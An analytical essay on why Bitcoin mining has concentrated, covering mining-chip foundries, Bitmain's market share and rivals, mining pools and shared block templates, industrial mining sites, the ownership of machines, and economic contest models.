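A mining machine uses more energy per hash than its chips alone. From the S15's specifications, Vorick estimated 42 J/TH for the chip and 57 J/TH for the whole machine, because fans and power conversion add about a third. He said new rivals would match the efficiency of an entire Bitmain machine with their bare chip, then lose another 40% when they put it on a board. One remedy is to wire the chips in series so that they share the incoming voltage. A conventional board steps 12 volts down to about half a volt and may have to carry 2,000 amps, wasting 12% of the power in the conversion. Wiring the chips in series cuts the current to about 50 amps and the waste to about 2%. Bitmain had worked through several generations of such problems by 2019, while a newcomer had to solve them all at once.

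### Two foundries

The first makers of mining chips had at least four foundries to choose from. By 2019, Vorick said, only TSMC and Samsung mattered. *Cryptocurrency Mining Hardware*, an industry report from 2020, agrees and estimates that mining chips might be a billion-dollar business for the two foundries together. The chip makers depended on TSMC far more than the reverse. TSMC's sales in 2019 were $34.6 billion, so even the whole billion would have been only about 3% of its revenue.

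In *The Next Squeeze in Bitcoin Mining Isn’t Power. It’s Silicon*, a 2026 newsletter, the consultant Smid finds that mining-chip makers are split between two foundries, TSMC and Samsung. TSMC makes Bitmain's S21 chips on its 5 nm process and chips for Bitdeer, a newer maker, on its 4 nm process. MicroBT and Canaan rely on Samsung, which Smid considers behind TSMC in both performance and the proportion of chips that work. Each foundry has its own design rules, so moving a chip from one to the other takes 12 to 18 months of re-engineering, and a competitor may release its next model in that time.

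This dependence matters most when capacity is short. During the chip shortage of 2021, Smid writes, the price of new machines rose from about $30 per TH/s to between $80 and $100, and waiting times stretched from weeks to six months or more. Miners who had already placed orders did well, while those buying on the open market paid more or waited. In 2026 Apple, Nvidia and other large customers were straining TSMC's 3 nm capacity, and they could offer multi-year commitments that a mining-chip maker could not. Foundries that ration capacity this way will tend to favour the largest and longest-standing mining customer over a newcomer, though this inference rests on how foundries generally treat customers, not on known refusals.

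### Late chips, bulk buyers and unsold stock

Makers of mining machines have few ways to set their products apart. A laptop can be slower than its rivals and still sell because it is light or has a good screen. A mining machine, as Vorick put it, either delivers a lot of hashrate for little electricity or is a worse product, so each generation tends to have one clear winner. A lower price can make up for some inefficiency, but only for miners with cheap power.

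To win, a chip maker also had to release its machines on time. At 16 nm, a maker waited 75 to 100 days between sending a design to the foundry and receiving chips, and even a streamlined project at 14 nm took at least six months. A firm with an existing design could tune it in as little as two weeks. By Taylor's figures for 2009 to 2017, if two equally good machines came out six months apart, the later one would earn only 18% as much bitcoin as the earlier one.

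Large miners also continued to receive new models first. David Rosenthal argues in *ASICs and Mining Centralization* (DSHR's Blog, 2018) that this happens whenever a model is scarce, because the maker serves its best customers first. Early delivery mainly affects who owns the hashrate, but it probably also helped Bitmain compete with other makers. Large miners had good reason to stay with the supplier that could deliver the most machines soonest, and their orders helped pay for its next chip.

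A fall in bitcoin's price hurts chip makers in two ways: miners stop ordering, and the chips already on order at the foundry arrive months later, when they are worth less. Bitcoin lost more than 80% of its value between late 2013 and early 2015, and HashFast, CoinTerra and KnCMiner had all gone bankrupt by mid-2016. *Cryptocurrency Mining Hardware* gives Canaan's 2019 gross margin as −36.3% on sales of $204 million, which means the goods Canaan sold had cost it about $278 million. Ebang, another Chinese maker, also reported falling sales and an inventory write-down in 2020, according to CryptoSlate's *Here’s why Bitcoin mining could reduce to two players*.

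Two of these pressures, rising design costs and short product lives, come from the chips themselves. Price crashes would have hurt any seller of mining equipment, but they did more damage because the equipment had no other use.

### Bitmain's share

Bitmain was founded in 2013 and soon had a successful line of mining machines, the Antminers. In 2017 it claimed about 70% of the market for mining chips. The prospectus for its planned Hong Kong listing, filed in September 2018, put its share of 2017 revenue from machines built on such chips at 74.5%. Vorick, quoted by DSHR's Blog, wrote in 2017 that one company made something like 80% of all Bitcoin mining chips. TrendForce's *Top Chinese Bitcoin Mining Rig Makers Reportedly Move Production to U.S* relays a claim by EE Times China that Bitmain had over 90% of the market for mining machines by 2018. These estimates measure different things and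 are too imprecise to show whether Bitmain's share rose or fell between 2017 and 2018.

Bitmain lost ground soon afterwards. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, says that Bitmain spent some years catching up with rivals, including MicroBT, Canaan, Ebang and Innosilicon, before it regained the technical lead in 2020 with the Antminer S19. In early 2020 the research firm TokenInsight credited Bitmain with 55% to 60% of the industry's earnings, MicroBT with 20%, Canaan with 10% and Ebang with 5%, as CriptoNoticias reported. In August 2020 the research team of BitMEX, a cryptocurrency exchange, tested the S19 Pro against MicroBT's M30S+. The Block's *Bitmain still has 'slight edge' over rival MicroBT, says BitMEX* (2020) reports that Bitmain's products used less energy but that the company had supply problems. Bitmain's attempt to list in Hong Kong had failed by then. Canaan had listed in New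 York in November 2019 but raised only $90 million.

The best figures come from the University of Cambridge survey, in which 46 mining firms reported the makers of the machines they were running on 30 June 2024. Weighted by hashrate, Bitmain had 82.0%, MicroBT 15.0% and Canaan 2.1%. The Herfindahl index is then:

82.0² + 15.0² + 2.1² = 6,724 + 225 + 4.4 ≈ 6,950

The remaining makers add less than one point. The market was therefore about as concentrated as one with 1.4 equal-sized makers. TokenInsight's figures for 2020 give an index of roughly 3,600 to 4,100, equivalent to about two and a half equal-sized makers.

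| Date | Source | What the share measures | Bitmain | MicroBT | Canaan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Bitmain's own claim | Mining chips | about 70% | – | – |
| 2017 | Bitmain's prospectus | Revenue from machines | 74.5% | – | – |
| 2017 | Vorick, quoted by DSHR's Blog | Bitcoin mining chips made | about 80% | – | – |
| 2018 | EE Times China, relayed by TrendForce | Mining machines | over 90% | – | – |
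| Early 2020 | TokenInsight, relayed by CriptoNoticias | Industry earnings | 55–60% | 20% | 10% |
| June 2024 | University of Cambridge | Hashrate of machines in use | 82.0% | 15.0% | 2.1% |

Bitmain's share may have risen less from 2020 to 2024 than it appears. TokenInsight measured a flow of money, whereas the University of Cambridge counted machines in use, some of them several years old. The United States also accounted for 75.4% of the activity reported in the Cambridge survey, which collected no data from China. Large American miners buy in bulk, which may favour Bitmain, so its share of the whole network could well be lower than 82%.

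Bitmain's worldwide share is unlikely to be much lower than half, though. The surveyed firms ran about 48% of the world's hashrate, and their Bitmain machines made up about 39% of the world total. Bitmain's share would fall below 50% only if its machines provided less than about a fifth of the remaining hashrate. If they provided 60% of it, Bitmain's share would be about 71%.

Newer figures combine the three Chinese makers' shares. In 2025 Reuters, citing TrendForce, put the total at over 90% of production, and *Chinese Dominance in Bitcoin Mining Poses a National Security Threat*, an advocacy paper, put it at more than 95%. Both figures are below the 99.1% in the 2024 survey, but the methods differ too much to show that the makers' combined share fell.

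### Vorick's charges and Bitmain's reply

Vorick, the lead developer of the cloud-storage network Sia, set up a company called Obelisk to make mining chips for Sia's coin and tried to compete directly with Bitmain. In May 2018, about eight weeks before Obelisk was due to ship its first machines, Vorick published a long account of the trade. *From Sia* (Gerard, 2018) reproduces much of it.

While Obelisk was still developing its chip, Bitmain released the Antminer A3, a machine for the same coin. Vorick estimated that Bitmain spent less than $10 million to bring it to market and took more than $20 million in orders within eight minutes of announcing it. A small first batch reached customers in under ten days, and videos appeared that showed owners earning $800 a day. Bitmain then sold a much larger second batch. Vorick suspected that this batch brought in over $100 million, more than its buyers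 could ever earn back, even with free electricity.

Miners share a fixed payout, however many machines they run. In Vorick's illustration, a coin pays miners $10 million a month and a batch of machines stays useful for a year, so miners together can earn at most $120 million. A maker that kept the machines could earn no more than that, but one that sells them can take in more, because each buyer judges a machine by what it earns today and cannot see how many others are on order. Vorick called this flooding and said Bitmain had done something similar with machines for another coin, Dash.

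The more serious charge against Bitmain was that it obstructed rivals. When Obelisk started, several people warned Vorick that Bitmain "plays dirty" and would stop any rival that tried to manufacture in China. Obelisk therefore kept its manufacturer's name secret and had a separate company order some of the parts. The manufacturer pulled out late on a Friday night with little explanation, when it was too late to find a replacement in reasonable time. Vorick put the cost at more than $2 million.

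Bitmain (2018) answered on its blog within days. It called the obstruction accusation a conspiracy theory, said China had too many suppliers for any one company to control, and noted that Vorick had twice admitted he had no evidence. It responded to the flooding accusation by saying it had limited each customer to one machine per batch at launch and restricted the number of machines in each round. It called Vorick's calculations speculation.

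The obstruction charge remains unproven. The warnings and the timing fit Vorick's story, but a manufacturer can drop a small customer for many reasons, and Vorick was a competitor who had to explain a loss. Still, Bitmain's point about the number of suppliers is weaker than it sounds, because a large customer would need to influence only the supplier Obelisk had chosen.

In its answer on flooding, Bitmain did not say how many A3s it sold, which would settle the matter. A limit of one per customer stops hoarding but doesn't cap total sales. When a reader asked why customers could now buy up to 50 of a later model, the Z9 mini, a company representative replied that the one-machine limit had applied only to the first batch. Another reader said that an A3's income had fallen from $11 a day to about $2 in the time it took to set up. That is one person's experience, but it is what a small buyer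 would see in a flooded market.

Bitmain's lead could be explained without either charge. Vorick himself also credits the company with laying out chips much faster than anyone else, and with economies of scale and a supply chain that rivals could hardly match. He concluded that a coin could have, at best, two or three comparable makers. Economists have since modelled the more extreme case in which a single producer supplies every miner.

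### New entrants since 2022

TheEnergyMag's *Estimating Bitcoin's Hashprice and ASIC Market Growth* attributes a new round of market entry since 2022 to slower progress in chip manufacturing. It names Block, led by Jack Dorsey; Auradine, backed by the mining company MARA; and Bitdeer, run by Bitmain co-founder Jihan Wu. According to Smid, machines used more than 30 J/TH with 7 nm chips and about half that with 5 nm chips, and makers are aiming for single digits at 4 nm. The University of Cambridge report also describes a slowdown, but notes renewed gains from 2023. It cites forecasts that new machines would reach 5.5 J/TH by the end of 2025, but Bitmain still rates its S23 Hyd at 9.5 J/TH.

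A chip maker that releases late loses less when each generation is only slightly better than the last. The penalty for being late has also shrunk as the network's growth has slowed. Hashrate rose from about 557 EH/s in mid-2024 to about 1,039 EH/s in late November 2026, or roughly 1% every two weeks, compared with the 13.7% that Taylor found for 2009 to 2017. At the recent rate, a machine that ran indefinitely would earn only about 6% of its lifetime bitcoin in its first three months, down from 57% at the earlier rate. The true figure is higher because real machines wear out and the block reward halves every four years, but a three-month delay no longer ruins a product.

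The same slowdown shrinks the market for entrants. Smid points out that a miner with machines at 19 J/TH has a strong reason to replace them if new ones use 10, but much less reason if new ones use 16. Low income also discourages miners from replacing machines. When Smid was writing, 1,000 TH/s earned well under $40 a day, and by December 2026 it earned $19.04.

Auradine shows how hard this can be for a new maker. Its Teraflux machines were nearly as efficient as Bitmain's best, and it had the backing of MARA, a large miner. Yet MARA's own fleet relied on Bitmain's Antminers, according to Batycka in *Bitdeer challenges MARA as top Bitcoin miner with 71 EH/s capacity*. As demand fell, even Bitmain and MicroBT had too much stock. Auradine has since renamed itself Velaura AI and now designs power-saving technology for AI accelerators. Smid thinks weak demand for mining machines almost certainly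 influenced the decision, and adds that foundries find a firm with AI customers more attractive.

Bitdeer has gone furthest, largely by making machines for its own mining. Bitmain spun it off in 2021, and Fortune's *Bitdeer* puts it at about 7% of global hashrate in March 2026. It has been replacing other makers' machines with its own. If even a third of its hashrate ran on its own chips, those chips would already have a larger share than Canaan's did in the 2024 survey. Batycka puts its latest chip at 6 to 7 J/TH. With the overhead that Vorick found in the S15, a complete machine would use between 8 and 9.5 J/TH, about the same as the S23 Hyd. Bitdeer is therefore a real competitor to Bitmain in design, but it depends on the same foundry, and a maker that mines with its own machines does little to give other miners more choice.

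Block's Proto has taken the opposite approach. Ahmad argues that mining would become less centralised if makers opened up their hardware, as suppliers of personal computer parts did, so that many firms could build on the same chips. Avalon and Bitfury sold loose chips in 2013, and other firms used them to build dozens of products. The market still narrowed, because those firms depended on someone else to design a competitive chip.

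Canaan's accounts show how little money there was in the business by 2026. *Value Destruction in Bitcoin Microchip Manufacturers* (2026) reports that Canaan lost $88.7 million in the first quarter on revenue of $62.7 million, which was down 68% from the quarter before. It expected revenue of only $35 million to $45 million in the second quarter. Its market value had fallen from about $5.5 billion in early 2021 to $280 million, although bitcoin's price had more than doubled. Canaan had also tried AI chips but closed that business in June 2025. It now earns part of its income by mining with its own machines and sells small miners that double as home heaters.

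Bitmain and MicroBT are private, so their margins are harder to judge. Their larger sales let them spread the cost of each new design over more units, and a long slump may well leave them with fewer rivals, as earlier slumps did. Large listed American miners are buying fewer machines while private firms, governments and households are buying more, which could work against Bitmain. This shift also makes the 2024 survey, which included many large American miners, a less reliable guide to who is selling the most now.

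The three Chinese makers have moved some assembly to the United States, mainly to avoid tariffs. MicroBT began in 2022, Bitmain started production there in December 2024, and Canaan began trial production after President Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025. The three companies still design the machines, and TSMC and Samsung still make the chips.

### Security concerns in the United States

Some Americans still worry about Chinese machines despite the move of assembly to America. In 2025 Auradine, which was then still selling mining machines, warned that hundreds of thousands of Chinese-made machines were connected to the US power grid. *Chinese Dominance in Bitcoin Mining Poses a National Security Threat* argues that someone could use them to disrupt the grid remotely or manipulate energy markets. Auradine stood to gain from restrictions on its competitors, but the concern has a precedent.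 In April 2017 outsiders found that Bitmain's firmware, the software built into its machines, regularly contacted a company server and would stop mining if the server sent a command to do so. Bitmain said this was an unfinished feature meant to let owners disable stolen machines, and released an update that removed it.

The firms in the University of Cambridge survey used 7.3 gigawatts, about three-quarters of it in the United States. If Bitmain's share in the United States was also 82%, its machines there drew about 4.5 gigawatts. Only 44.4% of the hashrate ran on the manufacturer's own firmware, and the rest used software from other suppliers or the miners themselves. As a rough estimate, a hidden switch in Bitmain's software would then have reached about 2 gigawatts, the output of about two large nuclear reactors. A switch built into the chips could reach more, but nobody has shown that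 one exists.

In November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Homeland Security had been investigating whether Bitmain's machines could be used to spy or to sabotage the grid. Bitmain denied that it could control them from China.

The United States has acted more firmly against Sophgo, an AI chip designer co-founded by Micree Zhan, who also co-founded Bitmain. In 2024 analysts took apart an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, and found a chip that matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Sophgo, but not Bitmain, to its Entity List, which bars companies from sending American technology to listed firms without a licence.

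The case showed that a foundry may not know where the chips it makes will end up. New American export rules have since put more of the burden of proof on designers. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reported on 22 November that foundries could no longer rely on a customer's own specifications for a chip's performance, and that TSMC had paused shipments to Chinese designers who would have to prove that their chips complied. The rules cover processes as old as 16 and 14 nm, and the products said to be at risk are chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. Bitmain's chips use a more advanced 5 nm process. If the pause extended to mining chips, Bitmain, which makes most of the world's mining machines, would lose its foundry. Smid estimates it would need at least a year to move its designs to Samsung.

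## 2010 to 2026: mining gathers in pools and industrial sites

Nearly everyone who buys machines from Bitmain or its rivals joins a pool, because a small miner working alone may wait decades for any income. Most of the hashrate comes from industrial sites, where electricity is cheaper and upkeep costs less per machine. Luck and electricity prices would matter with any kind of hardware, so pools and industrial sites are good places to look for concentration that mining chips did not cause.

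### The arithmetic of luck

In late November 2026, a miner with a millionth of the network's hashrate had about 1,040 TH/s, or roughly four of Bitmain's S21 XP machines. Miners together find about 52,600 blocks a year, so this miner can expect to find one every 19 years on average.

The actual wait could be much shorter or longer. Past failures don't change the odds of the next guess, so a miner who has waited ten years is no closer to a block than one who started today. The chance of finding nothing in a given period is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number of blocks in that time. For one year, λ is 0.053 and the chance of finding nothing is 95%. Over 19 years, that chance is still 37%. Meanwhile, electricity for the four machines costs about $6,400 a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

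In a pool, the same miner would receive about a millionth of each day's 450 new bitcoin, minus the pool's fee. At the rate Belov reports for early December 2026, that comes to about $20 a day. The fee slightly lowers the miner's average income, but the money arrives in time to pay the electricity bill.

A few miners still work outside pools. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) reports that independent miners had earned about 129 bitcoin from their 41 blocks by 28 November. The whole network found about 48,000 blocks in that time, so independent miners found fewer than one in a thousand.

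Income becomes steadier as a miner or pool grows. If it expects to find λ blocks in a month, the typical fluctuation is 1/√λ of that average. A pool with 0.1% of the hashrate expects 4.4 blocks a month, give or take 48%. With 1% it expects 44, give or take 15%, and with 25% the fluctuation is only 3%. A pool therefore needs just a few percent of the hashrate to offer a fairly steady income. Fluctuating income explains why small miners join pools, but it would leave room for twenty or more pools of equal size.

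Marek Palatinus, a Czech programmer known as Slush, started the first pool in late 2010, more than two years before the first mining chip reached a customer. Better hardware does not change a miner's odds once everyone has it. The owner of a millionth of the network's graphics cards would also have waited 19 years on average to find a block. The wait grows when total spending on mining rises faster than the miner's own budget, as it did when mining became an industry.

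### How a pool measures work and pays for it

A pool needs evidence of how much work each member has done. *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (Romiti, Judmayer and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method. The operator sends every member a template for the next block and a target much easier to meet than the network's. Whenever a member's machine finds a hash below the easier target, it sends the result to the pool as a "share", which proves that the machine has been guessing.

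If the pool sets the easier target so that the miner with a millionth of the network's hashrate finds a share every ten seconds, the miner will submit about 8,640 shares a day. Luck will change that number by only about 1%, so the pool can measure the miner's hashrate closely. About one share in 60 million will also fall below the network's target and produce a valid block.

The member cannot keep that block's reward. The template already assigns the new coins to the pool, and changing the recipient would change the header and invalidate the winning hash. A hostile member could still harm the pool by submitting ordinary shares and throwing away any that would make a block. A pool would struggle to catch a small member doing this, since an honest member of that size would also go years without finding a block. *Mining pools, stratumv2 and oblivious shares* (Towns, 2024) discusses a possible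 remedy, "oblivious" shares, which would prevent members from recognising a winning result.

Pools also differ in who bears the risk of bad luck. Some pay members only after finding a block. Others pay a fixed amount per share, equal to the average earnings of a share, even if the pool finds no blocks that day. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* lists AntPool, SpiderPool and several smaller pools as using "FPPS", or full pay-per-share, which includes average transaction fees in the fixed amount.

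Fixed payments suit members but require the operator to keep a reserve. In about one month in six, a pool with 1% of the hashrate will find at least seven fewer blocks than expected and owe its members over 20 bitcoin more than it earned. A pool with 25% needs a larger reserve in total but a much smaller one per unit of hashrate. This gives large pools a cost advantage unrelated to chips.

### GHash.io and the turnover of large pools

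In 2014 one pool grew large enough to threaten the network. GHash.io belonged to CEX.IO, a London company that also sold shares in mining capacity. The pool charged no fee, and in January its share of the hashrate passed 40%. Some members left after forum users urged them to, and CEX.IO promised to keep the pool from reaching 51%. In June it briefly passed half the hashrate. In response, Bitcoin developer Peter Todd sold half of his bitcoin, and the chip maker BitFury moved some of its machines out of the pool. In July CEX.IO promised to stay below 40%. The pool then lost share and closed in 2016.

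Members left, but January's warning had not kept the pool small. Each member benefited from a free and steady service, while everyone who held bitcoin shared the risk of a takeover. A miner with a thousandth of the hashrate would also have made almost no difference by leaving on its own.

Romiti and colleagues tried to identify which pool had found each block up to the end of 2018. They looked first at the address that received the new coins, because a pool using a false address would give away its own reward. If that failed, they used the text label that pools usually put in their blocks. From late 2013 to 2018, inequality between pools peaked around June 2014, April 2016 and January 2018. The largest pools also changed. BTC.com and ViaBTC, two of the three largest in early 2018, had not existed two years before, while BTCC, Bitfury and BW Pool, among the largest in 2016, had shrunk.

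In the four weeks from 19 February 2018, BTC.com found 25% of all blocks, AntPool 15% and ViaBTC 11%, for a combined 52%. Bitmain owned both BTC.com and AntPool, so it ran pools with about 41% of the hashrate while also selling most of the world's mining machines.

*Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, by the pseudonymous developer b10c (2025), tracks mining pools' shares of the hashrate from 2017 onwards. In May 2017 the two largest pools had less than 30% and the six largest had less than 65%, the lowest level since miners began to pool. From 2019 to 2022 the top two had around 35% and the top six about 75%. By December 2023 these figures had risen to more than 55% and 90%.

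Miners used mining chips throughout these years, so the type of hardware can't explain why pool concentration had fallen by 2017 and later rose so much. Foundry, an American pool, accounts for much of the later rise. It found its first blocks at the end of 2020 and had 30% of the hashrate by January 2023, after China's ban had moved many machines to North America. Pools also dominated Ethereum, which people then mined largely with graphics cards.

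### Pool shares in 2026 and shared templates

The table combines b10c's figures for April 2025 with two snapshots from Hashrate Index. Each snapshot covers about a thousand blocks, so luck can easily move a large pool's share by a percentage point or more.

| Pool | April 2025 | Mid-May 2026 | Early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry USA | 30% | 31.6% | 26.6% |
| AntPool | 19% | 15.3% | 21.0% |
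| F2Pool | 10% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| ViaBTC | 14.5% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | – | 10.7% | 7.0% |

With the smaller pools included, the October shares give a Herfindahl index of about 1,620, about what six equal pools would give. The index for machine makers in 2024 was about 6,950, so by this measure pools are much less concentrated than hardware supply.

However, some of these pools may not be making their own decisions. In *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), b10c compared the instructions that pools sent to their members. In Stratum V1, the older protocol for these messages, the instructions contain a short list of hashes that a machine uses to compute the digest of the block's transactions. If two pools send identical lists, their blocks contain the same transactions in the same order. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* reports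 that AntPool's block templates were 99% similar to Poolin's and 98% similar to BTC.com's.

Some similarity in pools' transaction choices is natural, since most pick the transactions with the highest fees. But No BS Bitcoin's *AntPool & Bitmain Acting as 'a Pool of Pools'* quotes b10c as finding that several pools also shared AntPool's custom choices about which transactions to favour, which is harder to explain as chance. mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends* concludes that these smaller pools pass on AntPool's work without running the software to build their own blocks. No BS Bitcoin also relays a guess that Bitmain covers the smaller pools' losses from bad luck if they use its templates. Nobody has confirmed this, though it would solve the reserve problem that fixed payments create for a small pool.

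In April 2025, b10c's list of suspected members included SecPool, Luxor, BTC.com, Braiins and Binance Pool. If all five still belonged to the group in October 2026, the group had 31.8% of the hashrate and had overtaken Foundry. The Herfindahl index would then be about 2,150, equivalent to fewer than five equal pools, and six template builders would account for 95% of blocks. These figures are an upper estimate for these pools, because the evidence is stronger for some than for others. *spiderpool mines two blocks at same height 963853* (2026) records a brief split in the ledger in August 2026, during which pools in the group did not all work on the same block.

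The group's share was higher in 2023 and early 2024, at about 40%. A pool can become dangerous well before it reaches half the hashrate. According to b10c, a pool with 40% has about an even chance of outpacing all the others over six blocks, the number that recipients of large payments commonly wait for.

### What limits a pool's power

Members can move to another pool within minutes by changing an address in each machine's settings, without switching anything off. Binance Pool, which launched in April 2020, shows that a pool can lose most of its hashrate. 中财网's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026), from a Chinese financial news site, reports that the pool's hashrate fell from about 26 EH/s in December 2025 to 9.2 EH/s in October 2026. In the week before it was due to close on 10 November, the pool found one block out of about 925.

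The threat of leaving restrains a pool operator only if members notice a problem and have a real alternative. Under Stratum V1, members receive hashes that don't show which payments the pool has left out. A miner who moved from BTC.com to Poolin while both used AntPool's templates would still have been working for the same template builder. Protos reports that many miners rarely or never leave Bitmain-led templates. MARA Pool, with 3.8% of the hashrate in October 2026, is private, so it has no outside members who could leave.

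Members who leave a pool can't always take their money with them. Poolin, once among the largest pools, froze withdrawals from its wallet service in 2022 and gave users IOUs. In July 2026 it sought bankruptcy protection in New Jersey. Law360's *Crypto Miner Poolin Hits Ch. 11 After China Ban, Market Slump* puts its liabilities at over $173 million and says Poolin blamed volatile prices and China's ban on mining. According to 吴说区块链's *吴说 7 月矿业资讯* (2026), a Chinese digest of mining news, Poolin owed about $164 million of the debt on the IOUs. Two earlier pools, P2Pool and Eligius, avoided this risk by paying members directly from each block's reward, so no operator held the coins.

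Newer protocols can let pool members build their own blocks. With Stratum V2, a miner can run a Bitcoin node, choose the transactions and tell the pool which block it is working on. The pool still counts shares and divides the reward. A pool operator who wanted to exclude a payment or rewrite recent blocks would need help from the members who build blocks.

The operator would still handle the payments and could refuse to pay for blocks it disliked. Pools can also adopt Stratum V2 without giving up control, since the design document that Towns quotes includes a mode in which members cannot choose transactions. Few miners have taken up the option of choosing their own transactions so far. OCEAN, a pool that lets members build their own templates, grew from less than 1% of the hashrate in April 2025 to 2.9% in October 2026.

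Large miners could also leave pools. CleanSpark, a listed American company, ran 50 EH/s in June 2026, about 5% of the network. Mining alone, it would find roughly seven blocks a day, and its monthly income would typically vary by about 7%. b10c suggests that some large American miners could leave Foundry for this reason. Most stay, which suggests that they value predictable payments or a pool's services even when bad luck is no longer a serious threat.

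### Why industrial sites are cheaper

The clearest advantage of large sites is cheaper electricity. American households paid an average of about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025. At December 2026 mining income, even Bitmain's S23 Hyd, its most efficient machine in the earlier comparison, breaks even when electricity costs 8.35 cents. A household paying 17 cents would therefore lose money by mining, though it can do better if it needs the heat and the machine replaces an electric heater.

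Industrial miners negotiate prices with power companies, and small differences matter a great deal. After paying for electricity at 5 cents per kWh, the owner of an S21 XP keeps 0.28 cents per TH/s a day. At 4 cents per kWh, the owner keeps 0.60 cents. Switching to an S23 Hyd, which has a newer generation of chips, would leave 0.76 cents with electricity at 5 cents, before counting the price of the new machine. Keeping the S21 XP and getting a 1.5-cent discount on power would leave about the same amount.

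Large sites can also earn money by switching off. Miners can stop their machines within minutes and lose only the income from that time, so grid operators and power suppliers pay some of them to stop when electricity is scarce. Riot Platforms, a listed miner with a large site in Texas, reported $31.7 million in power credits for August 2023, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month.

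Cooling and repairs also cost less per machine at scale. A liquid-cooled model such as the S23 Hyd needs pumps, pipes and equipment to release the heat, and many machines can share them. If one machine in twenty failed each year, a site with 38,000 machines would have about five failures a day, enough to keep technicians busy and justify a stock of spare parts. The owner of four machines would average one failure every five years and would probably have to send the machine away, losing income while it was gone.

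Large buyers also get lower prices and earlier delivery from the makers. In June 2026 BitFuFu, a listed mining company, installed 1,200 S21 XP mining machines and planned to add 2,000 more the next month. Mining chips made such purchases more important. People could mine at no extra hardware cost with graphics cards they already owned for games, but a mining machine has to earn back its whole price. Chips therefore removed an advantage small owners once had, though economies of scale in power and cooling predate the chips.

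### The limits of local power

A mining site's power supply limits its size. In late November 2026, producing 1% of the network's hashrate with S21 XP machines took about 140 megawatts, before cooling. A site using a gigawatt would have had about 7% of the network. Putting half of all mining in one place would have taken seven gigawatts, even if every machine there were as efficient as the S21 XP.

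Such connections take years to arrange, so existing ones have become valuable. According to 吴说区块链, MARA Holdings agreed in 2026 to buy an energy site of more than 1,200 acres in Matagorda County, Texas, where it expected one gigawatt of grid capacity by October 2027 and two by April 2028. Poolin set a minimum price of $52 million when it put two West Texas sites up for sale. NewsBTC's *Hut 8 Wins $140M Bid For Poolin’s Texas Data Centers* (2026) reports that Hut 8, another mining company, won with a bid nearly three times as high. Demand from AI companies, which also want sites with power, probably explains part of the gap.

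Cheap electricity also tends to come in small amounts. A remote hydroelectric dam or a gas well without a pipeline may have surplus power for a few hundred machines but never for 38,000. MicroBT's founder, Yang Zuoxing, listed running on gas-fired power and running alongside solar panels and batteries among the more promising uses of mining machines. Moderate size can also be enough. Fortitude, which mines Zcash rather than Bitcoin, has just over 60 megawatts across seven sites. It expects a new 12-megawatt site with power at about 4.5 cents to cut its direct cost per coin from around $70 to $40, although part of the saving would come from newer machines.

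These limits make it hard for a single site to dominate, but one company can own many sites, and many sites can be on the same power grid or under the same government. A site's operator may also run machines that belong to others. BitFuFu managed 15.3 EH/s of hashrate in June 2026 but owned only 3.5 EH/s of it.

### Who owns the machines

A block shows which pool found it but not who the pool's members are. Arnosti and Weinberg cite a 2017 estimate that eleven organisations had a majority of the hashrate. Researchers have since tried to learn more about who owns the mining machines by tracing payments from the pools.

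Romiti and colleagues did this for BTC.com, AntPool and ViaBTC over the four weeks from 19 February 2018. They first identified each pool's payments, which typically went to hundreds or thousands of addresses at once. They then grouped addresses that had jointly funded a single transaction, since the same party normally controls them all, and treated each group, or cluster, as one recipient.

| Pool | Share of rewards they could trace | Clusters | Clusters receiving half the traced payments |
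|---|---|---|---|
| BTC.com | 92% | 8,900 | 20 |
| AntPool | 30% | 5,082 | 15 |
| ViaBTC | 75% | 3,121 | 7 |

Romiti and colleagues conclude that fewer than 18 members took more than half the traced payments in each pool, although their own figure for BTC.com is 20. Payments within the pools look very concentrated on either count, but a cluster of addresses can belong to an exchange that receives coins for thousands of miners. Two exchanges, Bixin and Huobi, received between 16% and 24% of the traced payments in each pool. Romiti and colleagues also suspected that the ten largest unidentified clusters were exchanges or wallet services, because each contained more than 30,000 addresses.

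Together, these twelve clusters received 34% of BTC.com's traced payments and 47% of ViaBTC's. Customers of exchanges could therefore account for most of the apparent concentration. The study can also understate concentration, because a large miner that uses a new address for every payment can look like many small ones. The study is good evidence of where the coins went, but much weaker evidence of who owned the machines.

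*Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (Makarov and Schoar, 2021) traced payments over several years and estimated that about 50 miners, or 0.1% of the total, controlled close to half of mining capacity. It also found that concentration increased when bitcoin's price fell, as would happen if small miners with higher costs switched off first. The 49 firms in the University of Cambridge survey had a similar share in 2024. They weren't necessarily the 49 largest miners, so fewer could have held the same share.

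Listed companies give the most detailed figures, because they publish what they mine. In June 2026 all miners together earned about 13,500 new bitcoin. 吴说区块链 reports that Bitdeer produced 990 bitcoin that month, or about 7%, and CleanSpark produced 614, or between 4% and 5%. JPMorgan analysts estimated that the American-listed miners they followed together had roughly 30% of the network in 2025. No single company in these figures has a share close to that of the largest pools, or to Bitmain's share of machine sales. The remaining owners include private firms and governments, whose holdings are much harder to check.

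## 2018 to 2021: economic models of why mining concentrates

By 2018 Bitmain was selling about three-quarters of all mining machines, but no known owner of machines had close to that share of the hashrate. Economists have tried to explain these patterns with models in which miners compete for a fixed prize. In all of these models, miners with lower costs end up larger, but the models differ in how large those miners can grow.

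### How a small cost advantage becomes a large share

In the simplest model, each miner chooses how much hashing power to buy at a constant cost per unit, and receives a share of the prize equal to its share of all the hashing power. Arnosti and Weinberg point out that the economist Gordon Tullock published the same model in 1980. *Bitcoin Mining as a Contest* (Dimitri, 2017) applied this kind of contest to mining, and Arnosti and Weinberg then worked out how unequal the shares become when miners' costs differ.

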